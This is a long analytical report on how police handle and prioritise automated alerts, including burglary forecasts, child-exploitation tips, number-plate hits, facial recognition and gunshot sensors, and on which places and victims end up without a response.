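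Drawing lots would be unjust for some decisions. Pettigrew's *Normal Rationality*, a review of the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay collection of the same title, describes her analysis of the presumption of innocence. When the evidence in a criminal trial is evenly balanced, courts acquit rather than toss a coin, because society considers it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A choice between two burglary alerts has no such safer option, because wrongly neglecting an alert in one street is the same kind of mistake as wrongly neglecting one in another.

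Lotteries are hard to defend when someone has useful knowledge. If an analyst knows that a known burglar has just moved to one of the twenty areas, giving that area the same chance as the others ignores that information. It is more sensible to use a lottery to choose among the areas that remain after the analyst has applied the criteria he trusts.

### Picking and choosing

An overworked analyst might object that picking number eight is as random as drawing it from a hat, and quicker. Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser examined this kind of decision in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". In *Cass Sunstein: Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein quotes their definition of choosing as acting in a way "determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the alternatives. People pick when they are indifferent and take one anyway, like a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans.

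Unlike identical cans, I02's twenty burglaries must have differed in many ways, such as the time of day, the building and what the burglar took. But as Pettigrew explains, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser noticed that picking is common even among things that differ. The differences people know about may not affect value, or people may not know about the differences that do. Either way, they have no more reason to take one thing than another. This describes I02's position fairly well, if he was right that he had no criteria.

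Their paper also defends picking without a reason, since a person who insisted on a reason before taking a can of soup would go hungry. Sunstein adds that picking is easier than choosing and sometimes makes sense for government officials. An analyst who picks five alerts in a minute does more good than one who spends two days looking for reasons.

People who pick often tend to settle on a habit, such as always taking the can on the left. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser treat this as a second-order decision, a decision about how to make such decisions. "Serve the newest first" and "draw lots" are also second-order decisions. A force adopts such a rule in advance, so people can examine, criticise and change it, which they can't do with I02's picks on a busy Friday.

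Choosing by position also makes an analyst's picks hard to interpret later. A shopper who always takes the left-hand can does not like it better than the others. Similarly, if an analyst served one district in ten busy weeks out of twelve, a researcher could not conclude that he thought it was more dangerous, because it might just have been at the top of his list.

### Where people's picks fall

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people choosing among equivalent options do not spread their picks evenly, as a lottery would. *Choices from Identical Options* (Christenfeld, 1995) reports six studies of people choosing among things that differed only in position. In a supermarket with four rows of the same product, 71% of purchases came from the two middle rows, compared with the 50% expected from an even spread. People also favored the middle when they marked a box on a questionnaire or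 used a public toilet. According to the results reproduced on Skeptics Stack Exchange, the four stalls in a men's room at a Californian beach got 22%, 31%, 29% and 17% of the use, starting from the door. An analyst who picked among four alerts in this way would be almost twice as likely to choose the second as the fourth.

Christenfeld found the opposite with routes. People choosing among equally long routes with the same number of turns avoided the middle ones and preferred the first or the last, especially the last. *The initial segment strategy* (Bailenson, Shum and Uttal, 2000) reports his explanation that people put off the turn for as long as they can. In one of the paper's own experiments, 23 students chose between two routes of the same shape, one rotated by 180 degrees. They took the one that started with the straight section 64% of the time. In another experiment, people relied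 on this shortcut more under time pressure. The same may be true at a busy police desk, although choosing an alert is a different task from reading a map.

Bar-Hillel had come to expect people to prefer the middle option until one of her students studied restaurant menus, in the laboratory and with real diners, and found that dishes did slightly better at the beginning or end of the list. Her *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays* (2015) tries to explain when people favour the middle and when they favour the ends, using a few familiar psychological principles that the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* summarises. People take in a shelf of identical goods at a glance and reach for the middle, but they read a menu item by item and remember the first and last items best. Applied to police work, this would suggest that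 an analyst reading down a list favours the alerts at the top and bottom, while one looking at markers on a map favours those near the centre.

Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, dispute part of this explanation. They point to an experiment that showed nine products on a computer screen in a three-by-three grid. The product in the centre was 60% more likely to be chosen than similar products elsewhere, although it was no easier to reach. They think people assume that the best things are in the middle. In support, they reanalysed a study in which participants chose one of three faces or paintings. When all three were attractive, participants chose the left one 26 times, the middle one 44 times and the right one 27 times. When all three were unattractive, the counts were 23, 28 and 45.

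This disagreement makes it hard to say which alerts an analyst would favour. Burglary alerts are bad news, and the analyst is looking for the worst one, so a preference for the middle might disappear or be replaced by a preference for one side. But the three positions did not get equal shares in either condition of the reanalysed study.

None of these experiments tested police analysts, and the size of the effect varied widely. In one set of experiments summarised by The Psychologist, people chose the middle of five items about 23% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A bias that small would hardly matter for twenty alerts. The participants also had nothing at stake, while an analyst knows that a family may be burgled if he picks badly. He might take more care, but that would be of limited help if he had no criteria for choosing.

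Even a small bias could matter if the order of alerts on the screen is related to the benefit. Suppose an analyst always picked the first five. If the program listed the newest alerts first, he would be following the newest-first rule without knowing it, and the alerts he picked would have 60% of their follow-ups still to come. If it listed the oldest first, they would have 4%. A lottery would give 28% in either case, so an arbitrary pick can do better or worse than a lottery depending on how the list is sorted.

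### Imitating chance

An analyst who knows about these habits could try to correct for them by picking more randomly, but people are not good at this, even when they have a strong incentive. People who write multiple-choice tests want to hide the right answer, and the best way is to put it in a random position. *Guess Where* (Attali and Bar-Hillel, 2003) found that in isolated questions, test writers preferred the middle positions to the outer ones by up to three or four to one. People guessing the answers had the same preference, contrary to the standard assumption in testing theory that they guess at random.

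In complete tests, the bias nearly disappears because test writers even out the positions. Attali and Bar-Hillel call this balancing excessive. In a test of twenty questions with four possible answers each, a truly random procedure would put exactly five correct answers in each position only about 1% of the time, so a key that always comes out even is a sign that a person arranged it.

An analyst who wanted his picks to look fair might do the same with districts. Suppose twenty alerts fall in five districts, which have one, two, four, five and eight of them, and he picks one from each district. The only alert in the first district is certain to get a patrol, while the eight in the last district have an average chance of one in eight. A lottery among all twenty would have given each alert a one in four chance. Spreading patrols across the city may be a good policy, but a researcher who treated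 his picks as random draws from all twenty alerts would get the average chance wrong in four of the five districts.

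## Which places, victims and offences are left without a response

Most burglaries never reached the list of twenty active alerts from which the analyst I02 chose. The software had already excluded those in the wrong place or without the right features, and operators had rejected others as one-offs. After I02 chose, patrol officers decided which streets to visit. Researchers can use police records to count the burglaries the software left out. The evidence on operators' and patrol officers' decisions comes mostly from interviews, and the only evidence for arbitrary picks like I02's is his own account.

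### Homes outside the forecast areas

In the first Baden-Württemberg trial, 3 of the 69 burglaries in the rural district of Calw happened inside a near-repeat area or its fringe, compared with about 175 of 274 (63.9%) in the city of Karlsruhe. Operators hardly ever created free alerts for burglaries outside these areas, so a household in Calw had almost no chance of extra patrols after a burglary next door.

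Many burglaries in the city also led to no alert. About 99 burglaries in Karlsruhe fell outside the areas, compared with 66 in Calw. A burglary inside an area also had to have the right features to trigger an alert. The Karlsruhe police headquarters, which is responsible for the city, Calw and several other districts, relayed 72 alerts in those six months. Even if all of them had been for burglaries in the city, 202 of the city's 274 burglaries, or 74%, would have led to no alert.

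Leaving out the countryside may have done little harm. Operators doubted that PRECOBS was much use there, and if few rural burglars return to the same neighbourhood, alerts would have helped residents little. Residents would have lost more if commanders had moved officers from villages to alerts in town. The evaluation compared police presence in each circle with and without an alert, so it does not show where the extra cars came from.

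A neighbourhood could also lose patrols if its burglaries are discovered late. In the trial, 61% of alerts reached the station within 24 hours of the burglary, but alerts for streets where residents travel a lot may arrive after most of the risk has passed. Nobody has compared such streets with others.

### Burglaries that operators discard

Operators were looking for burglaries by professionals. In the chapter *Humans and machines* of their book, Egbert and Leese quote an operator, I79, who ruled out near repeats when someone had broken into a basement and stolen bicycles. "Those are not the professionals that we want to target," he said. Another operator, I76, gave the example of a burglary in which someone had taken back only a television after a break-up.

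I79 expected no near repeat, but he also said which offenders the police wanted to target. A near repeat can be likely even when the police are not targeting that kind of offender, because a thief who finds one poorly locked basement may well try the next. An operator who discards the alert because bicycle thieves are not the target leaves those basements without patrols for a reason unrelated to risk.

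When a former partner commits the burglary after a break-up, the operator is probably right that the neighbours are in no greater danger. But the former partner may return to the same flat, so the victim could need more protection than the victim of a professional burglar. A patrol alert meant to protect the neighbourhood is a poor way to provide that protection. Rejecting the alert does no harm if another police unit takes up the case.

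Nobody has counted how many alerts operators discarded for these reasons. In the two Baden-Württemberg trials, they rejected 58 of 514 forecasts for all reasons combined. The choice of areas mattered more, leaving out about 165 burglaries in Karlsruhe and Calw alone during the first trial. Operators' judgement would have had a larger effect in forces where they accepted only half of all alerts.

### Streets that patrols skip

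An operator can replace the circle around a burglary with an area bounded by main roads or railway tracks, assuming that the burglar will not cross them. Patrol officers then adjust the area again. One officer, I06, told Egbert and Leese that he had "a rough area in mind" rather than keeping to the circle or the coloured squares. A house 300 m from the burglary but across the tracks could be inside the software's circle and still get no patrol.

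The coloured squares narrowed the area further. According to three interviewees, some patrol officers kept to the red squares and neglected the yellow and green ones. Suppose a circle contains two red squares and six others, and each red square has had three times as many burglaries as each of the others. If follow-up burglaries are distributed in the same way, half of them will happen outside the red squares. Starting with the red squares is a good use of a single hour, but an officer who never leaves them loses half of the possible benefit.

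These interviewees were describing what they believed patrols did, and forces could not track cars to check. The anonymised signals that researchers used in Baden-Württemberg would not have shown whether they were right either, because the signals measured police presence in squares 350 m wide. The coloured squares are smaller, so a single measurement could combine a red square with a green one.

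Officers may also leave a forecast area because they doubt the forecast. For *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019) rode along with officers in Philadelphia during a randomised experiment that assigned marked and unmarked cars to small predicted areas. Officers complained that the predictions were wrong about places and times and that the assignment made it harder to help colleagues, though some said the predictions had deepened their own knowledge. If a colleague calls for help while an officer is assigned to a quiet predicted area, the officer will probably leave to help.

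### Targets chosen from experience

A force without a rule for ranking alerts could rely on people who know the area, as the Dutch intelligence officers studied by Waardenburg and colleagues did when they had to explain their choice of areas to managers. That would favour places where an officer can explain the risk over places that only have a high score from the algorithm. This is an inference, because Marciniak's summary of the research does not report how many areas gained or lost attention.

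A police commander in Cambridgeshire measured how far officers' choices differ from a statistical list. He ranked streets and suspects by three years of recorded crime, once by number of offences and once by their harm, measured in recommended days of imprisonment. He then asked officers to name the top ten in their area without maps, computers or help from colleagues.

| What officers had to name | Police officers asked | Average share of the top ten named |
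|---|---|---|
| Streets with the most crimes | 72 | 23% |
| Streets with the most harm | 72 | 26% |
| Suspects with the most offences | 40 | 9% |
| Suspects who had caused the most harm | 40 | 5% |

The last figure is probably too high. In the same results, only two of the 40 officers named anyone in the top ten for harm, and each named only one person, so officers named an average of 0.5% of the top ten.

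Officers missed about three quarters of the worst streets, though they did far better than they would have by guessing. In an area with 500 streets, ten picked at random would include on average only 2% of the top ten. Officers in towns and villages correctly named 17% of the top ten streets by number of crimes, compared with 27% for officers in the two cities. Officers with longer service or more confidence were not noticeably more accurate. In an earlier comparison in Northern Ireland, more than 97% of the streets officers marked as hot spots were not hot spots, and officers missed 60% of the real ones.

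One of the streets that Cambridgeshire officers often named in a survey, a group of residential cul-de-sacs in Peterborough, ranked only 44th by number of crimes. Officers may remember a victim at home better than a series of thefts from shops or fights outside bars. If so, choosing from memory would favour residential streets over commercial ones, but the survey did not test this explanation.

The survey is weaker evidence about burglary alerts, because it asked officers to recall the worst streets of the past three years, while I02 had a list of twenty places and had to judge which would have another burglary within days. The statistical ranking also includes only crimes that somebody reported or the police discovered, so it is an imperfect standard for judging the officers.

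### People without a high score

In the English force that Marciniak studied, a risk tool changed what counted as a priority. The force dissolved its teams for particular types of crime and scored known offenders instead. A manager explained that officers might now prioritise a shoplifting arrest because the suspect was "a really nasty individual". Police could then treat two shopkeepers with the same loss differently because of the thief's record. Marciniak asks whether this justifies giving one victim's case more resources than another's.

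The score counted only offences that had led to a conviction or were still before the courts, so it gave little warning about people without a record. A detective chief inspector described a woman who received threats by post until somebody stabbed her. The case had moved quickly, and no earlier offence had raised a score. Records were also missing for offenders from outside the force's area. A neighbourhood sergeant said drug use and repeated minor offences in the town centre mattered to residents but did not produce high scores.

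The tool also helped police notice danger they had missed. A chief inspector recalled that a neighbour had called, worried about two brothers, one of whom had threatened the other. The officers who visited did not recognise the risk, but a high score led a colleague to check the history, and police then put much stronger safeguards in place.

The chief inspector could not tell from the scores whom to drop when there were too many people to deal with. Working with one person took three to six months, but a couple of new names would appear within a week or two, by the next meeting. The chief inspector could replace people already on the list, add the new ones despite the lack of capacity, or ignore the new ones. "There's no policy, there's no procedure, it's done on gut," said the chief inspector, who aimed to manage perhaps the top one or two.

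Marciniak calls the resulting list arbitrary. The remark closely resembles I02's, although this officer had a ranking and at least tried to start at the top. If the force could manage two people at a time and two new names appeared every fortnight, there would be between six and thirteen names for each place that became free.

*The Practice of Predictive Identification* (Jansen, 2024) drew on twelve interviews with specialists and senior officers in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It found that the existence of a prediction alone gave police an incentive to intervene, because they might be held responsible if the predicted harm occurred. Police have no such incentive when a person or street has no prediction. The interviews concerned systems that assess individuals, but the same pressure could widen the gap in police attention between places with and without burglary alerts.

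### How the choice of offence moves patrol cars

Software that forecasts several offences would still leave some places without a patrol, because a car near a likely assault may be far from a likely theft. In *Prescriptive Analytics in Urban Policing Operations*, Brandt, Dlugosch and colleagues (2022) calculated this trade-off for San Francisco using a computer model, without moving any real patrol cars.

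The researchers used 23,642 incidents from August and September 2013, of which 30% were thefts, 9.3% assaults and 4.7% burglaries. They divided the city into squares 300 m wide and each day into six four-hour blocks. For each block, a model trained on the previous four weeks estimated how concentrated thefts or assaults would be in every square. A second program then placed 5, 25 or 50 police cars.

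It placed them with one of two aims. For deterrence, it maximised the amount of predicted crime close to a car:

coverage = sum of the predicted crime in all squares within 500 m of a car

For a fast response to calls, it aimed to minimise the average distance between a crime and the nearest car. The researchers then compared each placement with the crimes that actually happened.

When the program placed 25 cars using only assault forecasts, the cars covered fewer thefts than when it used theft forecasts, but in the best placements for coverage, the average distance to a theft fell. Assaults were concentrated in a smaller part of downtown than thefts, so the program needed fewer cars there and could send the others elsewhere.

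An invented city with three districts shows how both can happen at once.

| District | Expected thefts | Expected assaults |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown core | 6 | 4 |
| Downtown edge | 4 | 1 |
| Outer district | 3 | 2 |

Two police cars each cover one district. The downtown edge is 1 km from the core, and the outer district is 5 km from both. If police place the cars by thefts, they choose the core and the edge, which leaves the outer district without a car. This covers 10 of 13 thefts, and the average distance from a theft to the nearest car is 1.15 km. If they place the cars by assaults, they choose the core and the outer district, which leaves the edge without a car. This covers only 9 thefts, but the average distance falls to 0.31 km.

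The police could also combine the two offences. If one assault counts as much as *w* thefts, the second car is worth 4 + *w* at the downtown edge and 3 + 2*w* in the outer district. The outer district gets the car if *w* is greater than 1, so judging an assault to be even slightly more serious than a theft moves the car 5 km.

In San Francisco, the researchers also gave the two forecasts equal weight. Thefts were over three times as common, so one assault counted about as much as three thefts. The results for thefts worsened much less than when the program considered only assaults. For assaults, the placements that maximised coverage were worse on both measures than those that considered assaults alone.

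Forecast accuracy also affected where the cars were placed. The researchers deliberately built some weak models, which were worse at locating hot spots and so spread the cars more widely. When there were few cars, this lowered coverage but also shortened the average distance to a crime. A less accurate forecast could therefore mean that outlying districts had a car nearby more often.

Brandt and colleagues think it impractical to agree on a weight for every offence, because the weights would be subjective and have to change with the time of day. They suggest choosing a few important offences, calculating the best placements for those and then checking what happens to the other offences. The same check could show whether a placement disadvantages particular social groups. A force that uses burglary alerts could check which other offences occur in the streets its extra patrols leave.

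The results depend on two assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. The model treats a crime within 500 m of a car as covered, but the car would not necessarily have prevented it. The model also assumes that the nearest car is free. The researchers think this second assumption makes little difference with 25 or more cars, since San Francisco had only about 25 thefts and assaults in each four-hour block. It would make a large difference at I02's stations, where cars went from one emergency to the next.

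### Effects on later data

Forecasts rely on police records, so the places that get patrols this year can affect next year's forecasts. Critics often worry that patrols find more crime wherever they go, which then attracts more patrols. For burglary, patrols could instead lead to fewer recorded crimes and so fewer patrols, because victims usually report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby.

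Suppose two areas would each have 40 burglaries a year without extra patrols, including 12 near repeats, or 30%. An analyst regularly picks alerts in the first area, and patrols there prevent 4 of the near repeats. That area now records 36 burglaries, including 8 near repeats, or 22%. If the developer requires at least 25% when it next updates the map, the first area loses its alerts and the second keeps them, although the underlying risk is the same. The developer cannot correct for the analyst's picks because nobody recorded them. PRECOBS usually draws on five years of data, which would reduce this effect. No evaluation has yet shown that an area lost its alerts this way.

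Offences that police discover themselves are more likely to follow the pattern that critics describe. In the first Baden-Württemberg trial, officers carried out an average of 16.5 identity checks and 9.4 vehicle checks per alert. At that rate, five alerts would bring about 80 identity checks and 47 vehicle checks to the chosen streets. If officers find drugs there, they record the find for those streets, while any drugs in the other streets remain unknown. These records would not affect PRECOBS, which uses only burglary data, but a program that forecasts drug offences might send patrols back to the same streets.

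Whom officers decide to check also affects the records. One senior officer, I50, told Egbert and Leese about checking two Romanians in a parked car in a residential area and said that "of course" they were burglars. If other officers share this assumption, extra patrols will produce more records about Romanians than about other people behaving in the same way, though a single remark cannot show how often this happens.

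A researcher who later wants to know who went without a patrol can reconstruct only some of the decisions.

| Decision | Who may miss out | What a researcher can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of forecast areas | Rural homes and parts of cities | The number of burglaries outside the areas |
| Triggers and settings | Neighbours of burglaries with few matching features | The number of burglaries without an alert, if the force keeps its old settings |
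| Rejection by the operator | Neighbours of basement break-ins and suspected private disputes | The number of rejections, and the reasons if the operator wrote them down |
| Choice among accepted alerts | Unknown | Nothing, unless the force records which alerts it postponed |
| Patrol | Homes in yellow and green squares | Very little without data on where cars went |

None of these studies measures how many burglaries happened because an analyst picked one alert over another. Even counting every burglary in the streets I02 left out would overstate the harm, because patrols would have prevented only some of them, and sending a car there would have meant taking it away from the streets he picked.

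## How other police units sort automated alerts

I02 could not check whether his twenty alerts were right, because each was about a burglary that might happen later. Most other automated alerts that police receive are about something that has reportedly already happened, such as someone uploading an illegal image, driving a stolen car past a camera or firing a gun. Officers can check these alerts by opening the file, looking at the number plate or searching the street for cartridge cases. This lets them discard false alerts with more confidence than a burglary analyst can, but they still need a way to rank the genuine ones when there are too many.

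### Reports of online child abuse

American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. Platforms can generate reports automatically with software that recognises copies of known images by a digital fingerprint, called a hash. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and forwards the report to the police there. In the United States, many reports go to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which investigates the report itself, passes it to a local force or sets it aside.

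*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people who work with reports of suspected online child sexual exploitation, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff of platforms and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The US task forces that investigate these crimes received 908,762 reports in 2023, of which NCMEC considered 670,491 actionable. That averages about 11,000 actionable reports a year for each task force, or 30 a day. One detective could be responsible for 2,000 reports a year, and a full investigation of one report, with searches, interviews and forensic work on devices, could take six months. Estimates of the share of reports that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%.

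Each task force has its own policy for ranking reports, but the interviews suggest that these policies leave officers a lot of discretion. One task force officer called the work more of an art than a science. An employee of a non-governmental organisation said that police "hold their finger up in the air to feel the wind". Many interviewees put a report first if they recognised the name in it, for example because the person was a registered sex offender or a local teacher. One interviewee argued that people unknown to the police should perhaps come before known offenders, because nobody knows how dangerous they are. A former officer had preferred reports from a platform where it was easy to tell whether the user was culpable. Unlike I02, who said he had no criteria, these officers had some, but two of them could have ranked the same reports in opposite orders.

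Officers also distrusted the priority ratings. One said many big cases came from reports of a single file with the lowest rating. In another investigation, a report about one uploaded image led to five arrests, including the arrest of a parent who was selling their son for abuse.

The ratings may still be useful despite such cases. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 reports get the lowest rating, and 1% of those would lead police to a child in danger, compared with 5% of the other 1,000. The lowest-rated reports would then include 90 of these cases and the others 50, even though a higher-rated report is five times as likely to be one. To find out whether its own ratings work this well, a task force could investigate a small random sample of low-rated reports and compare the results with those from higher-rated reports.

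### Reports that look the same

According to Grossman and colleagues, officers have trouble with both the volume of reports and deciding which to investigate first. An officer may have two reports, each about a person who uploaded a single image, and be unable to tell from them that one investigation will lead nowhere and the other will uncover ongoing abuse. In an article for Lawfare, the same researchers add that officers believe they waste time on reports they should have ranked lower and overlook others that would have revealed abuse.

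Part of the cause is that platforms often leave fields in the report form empty, sometimes because their staff do not know which ones matter to the police. According to *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of the study, the most useful details are the internet address from which the user uploaded the file, the time of the incident, the file or chat itself, and anything that identifies the offender or victim.

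The law is another cause. In 2021, a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform viewed it first. If the platform has not ticked the box confirming this, NCMEC does not open files bound for American police, and many officers apply for a warrant. Some then discover that the file is a meme shared out of outrage or as a joke. Officers therefore have to use some of their capacity to find out which reports to investigate. If all 30 of a task force's daily reports needed a warrant and each warrant took two hours of work, the warrants alone would occupy seven or eight full-time staff.

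Platforms have little reason to withhold reports. An employee of one platform thought it best to report too much and asked the researchers whether that was right. NCMEC must make every report available to law enforcement, so the doubtful ones end up with the police. Doubtful burglary alerts reached the police in a similar way, because operators accepted them to avoid blame.

Postponing a report could also mean losing evidence. At the time of the study, platforms had to keep the reported material for only 90 days. A former officer recalled turning to reports that had waited behind more urgent cases and often finding that the platform had already deleted the account information.

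### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025, the latest full year, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC attributes the fall to platforms now being able to bundle reports of the same viral content, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. The 20.5 million reports of 2024 covered 29.2 million incidents, so the fall does not mean that there was less abuse. Bundling reduces the number of reports police have to sort, but mostly by removing duplicates they would have put last anyway.

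NCMEC does some of the ranking before the police see a report. In 2025, it escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Its analysts also label images and videos with the children's approximate age and features such as violence. Software recognises labelled files when they are reported again, so the analysts can concentrate on new images, in which a child may still be suffering abuse.

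*Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026) gave the US Senate an example of how fast this can work. In February 2026, NCMEC staff received images of the abuse of an infant that appeared to be new. They found a likely address in Louisiana from data embedded in the files, and police identified the child and arrested a suspect within five hours of the referral. NCMEC chose this case to illustrate its work, so it doesn't show how quickly such cases usually move.

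The other 399 in 400 reports still reach the police without an urgent flag, and many are of poor quality. Shehan points out that the law obliges platforms to report but not to send timely or substantive information. In 2025, more than 10% of industry reports lacked the details needed to tell where the offence had occurred. Amazon AI Services alone sent over a million reports about suspected material in AI training data. According to The Washington Times (2026), none of them included a location or a suspect.

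Those million reports probably disrupted triage less than their number suggests, because an officer can see at once that there is nothing to investigate. A report that looks actionable but turns out to contain a meme takes much longer to rule out. NCMEC says reports from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI improved considerably in early 2026. Better reports are easier to rank, but they also give detectives more leads to choose from.

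Congress also changed the rules for the task forces. According to *PROTECT Our Children Reauthorization Act of 2025*, a summary by RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, the new law requires NCMEC to give police more information with its referrals and limits the task forces' civil and criminal liability for decisions about leads.

If legal protection made blame nine times as bad as a wasted alert instead of nineteen times, the threshold for rejecting an alert in the earlier calculation would rise from 5% to 10%. Detectives could then set aside more weak leads, but also more that would have led to a child. The law requires task forces to report each year how many child victims they identify, which may eventually help show whether they choose alerts well.

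### The Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool

British investigators have the Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool (KIRAT) for a later stage, when police already have a suspect. The National Crime Agency refers suspects to local forces in volumes that the College of Policing calls unprecedented, and KIRAT is meant to help forces decide whom to investigate first. A glossary entry by the police inspectorate HMICFRS, *Kent internet risk assessment tool (KIRAT)*, describes it as a way to assess the risk posed by someone who views indecent images of children, and how likely they are to abuse a child in person.

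To see how such a tool could help, suppose a force has 1,000 suspects, 100 of whom have abused a child in person. The tool rates 390 suspects as high risk, of whom 90 are abusers and 300 are not. The force can investigate 200 people this month.

| How the force chooses 200 suspects | Abusers it reaches on average |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 20 |
| At random from the 390 rated high risk | 46 |

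The tool more than doubles the number of abusers police reach, even though more than three quarters of the people it rates as high risk have not abused a child in person. But 390 suspects share the same rating, so the force has to choose among them in some other way. It would also have to decide what to do about the remaining 610, ten of whom are abusers. If it always starts with new high-risk suspects, it may never get to those 610.

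In the peer-reviewed article *KIRAT*, Long, Alison and colleagues (2016) examined the validity of the tool's second version. Such a validation compares the risk ratings with what is known about the suspects' offences. This is easier than testing a burglary forecast, because a patrol can prevent the burglary that would have proved the forecast right, whereas an investigation cannot undo past abuse.

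If police search the devices of high-risk suspects more thoroughly, they will discover more of the abuse in that group than in others, and KIRAT will appear more accurate than it is. Testing the tool on cases from before a force adopted it would avoid this problem. Even valid ratings might change little if detectives already recognised the most dangerous suspects or did not follow the ratings. According to the College of Policing's page, significant limitations undermine KIRAT. The page describes a project on how forces combine the tool with local judgement and other practices.

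### Number-plate hits

Automatic number-plate recognition (ANPR) cameras read the plates of passing vehicles and compare them with lists of vehicles of interest. *NASPLE v3.5*, the British standards for this system, calls a match a hit. The national lists include stolen vehicles, vehicles that need an operational response and vehicles circulated by other European countries, according to *National ANPR standards for policing and law enforcement*. The number of hits depends on how many vehicles are on the lists and how often those vehicles pass cameras. A listed car that passes four cameras each way on a daily commute produces eight hits a day.

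Police do much of the ranking before a hit occurs. British police have written response priorities, and whoever puts a vehicle on a list already knows why police want it. Suppose a control room has one free patrol car and gets two hits within a minute, one for a car that a kidnapper may be driving and one for an uninsured car. Almost everyone would choose the first. Ranking by seriousness works here because the reasons for the hits differ so much, but it would not help with two uninsured cars. I02's alerts also shared a single reason, since all of them were for burglaries.

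The control room can also check a hit in seconds. The College of Policing tells investigators to compare each hit with the image of the plate, in case the camera has misread a character, and to place a marker on a vehicle only when they have reliable intelligence to support it. The camera identifies the car and not the driver, so even a correct reading can mislead them.

Hits from automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) cameras lose their value quickly, so they do not pile up as burglary alerts do. At 50 km/h, a car has travelled more than 8 km after ten minutes. If no patrol is free, the car drives on but stays on the watchlist, and the next camera it passes can trigger another hit. *National ANPR Service*, the official data protection assessment, says only that police may send resources to stop a vehicle after an alert.

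Rules like these cannot show how often a patrol car was free to respond. The *National ANPR Service compliance dashboard* is based on a regular survey in which forces report, among other things, whether they manage their vehicle lists properly. A well-kept list prevents pointless hits, such as those for a stolen car already returned to its owner. To test whether its response priorities work, a force would also have to count its hits and stops at each priority level. If it stopped the same share of high-priority and low-priority vehicles, the rule would be making no difference.

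### Live facial recognition

The Metropolitan Police in London use cameras, often mounted on a van, to compare the faces of people in the street with a watchlist. When the software finds a match, an operator compares the two faces before officers decide whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that these deployments led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. A motion before the London Assembly in July 2026 put total arrests since the force began using the technology at more than 2,100 (London Assembly, *Live Facial Recognition*, 2026).

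The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the software falsely matched ten people in the year to September 2025, when the cameras scanned more than three million faces. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, but the share of alerts that are false matters more to an operator. If each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, that share was at most about 1%. An operator who sees a hundred correct matches for every false one may well stop looking closely.

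Officers did not stop four of the ten people the software misidentified, which suggests that someone noticed the mistake in those cases but not in the other six. Eight of the ten were black. Ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate of how often the software misidentifies black people, and the figure also depends on where police took the cameras and who walked past. The count also could not include correct matches that operators wrongly dismissed, because the person walks on and nobody finds out.

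Police can keep this stream of alerts within capacity because they decide when to switch on the cameras and can have officers waiting nearby. They do most of the prioritisation when they decide who goes on the watchlist. The courts were looking for 549 of the people arrested and the Met for 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objects that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. The arrest figures and this objection can both be true, because a watchlist may include people whom police only want to check on.

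The remaining backlog is of wanted people rather than alerts. Suppose police are looking for 1,000 people and 50 of them walk past a camera van. Those 50 are the easiest to arrest, even if some of the other 950 are far more dangerous. A strict watchlist ensures that everyone the police stop is worth stopping, but the order in which they reach people on the list depends on who happens to walk past the van.

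### Gunshot sensors

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects gunfire, estimates its location and alerts the police. In Durham, North Carolina, police received 1,447 notifications of gunfire from the area where they tried the system, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024). Of these, 57% came from the microphones alone, 28% from emergency calls alone and 15% from both, so the system more than doubled the number of notifications.

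From December 2022, a written rule in Durham made every report of a gunshot, from a sensor or a caller, a Priority 2 incident and required police to send two cars immediately. The roughly 825 notifications that came only from sensors would have required about 1,650 car trips. The rule put these alerts ahead of less urgent calls but did not rank them against one another or add any cars.

Officers who respond to a gunshot alert can look for a victim, a witness or cartridge cases. If they find any, the alert was right. If they find nothing, someone may have fired a gun and left, or the microphones may have picked up a firework. This makes a gunshot alert easier to confirm than a burglary forecast but almost as hard to refute.

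Chicago had many more alerts. Its sensors detected 85,572 incidents between February 2017 and the end of 2019, about 81 a day, while the city was still adding districts to the network. In an early version of a study of the city's emergency response, the economist Topper estimates that an average of 3.35 officers responded to each alert and spent about 20 minutes on it. That comes to about 90 officer hours a day, or eleven eight-hour shifts.

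To find out who had to wait as a result, Topper used the fact that the city introduced the sensors district by district between 2016 and 2022. Suppose officers in two districts took an average of ten minutes to reach urgent calls. A year after one district gets sensors, the average is twelve minutes there and eleven in the other. Citywide causes probably account for one of the two extra minutes in the district with sensors, and the sensors for the other. This comparison only works if response times in both districts would have changed by the same amount without the sensors.

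With this method, the later version of the study finds that after a district got sensors, police took 23% longer to send officers to emergency calls, and officers arrived 13% later. The probability of an arrest fell by 9%. These callers were reporting other emergencies and could not have known that a sensor alert had caused the delay.

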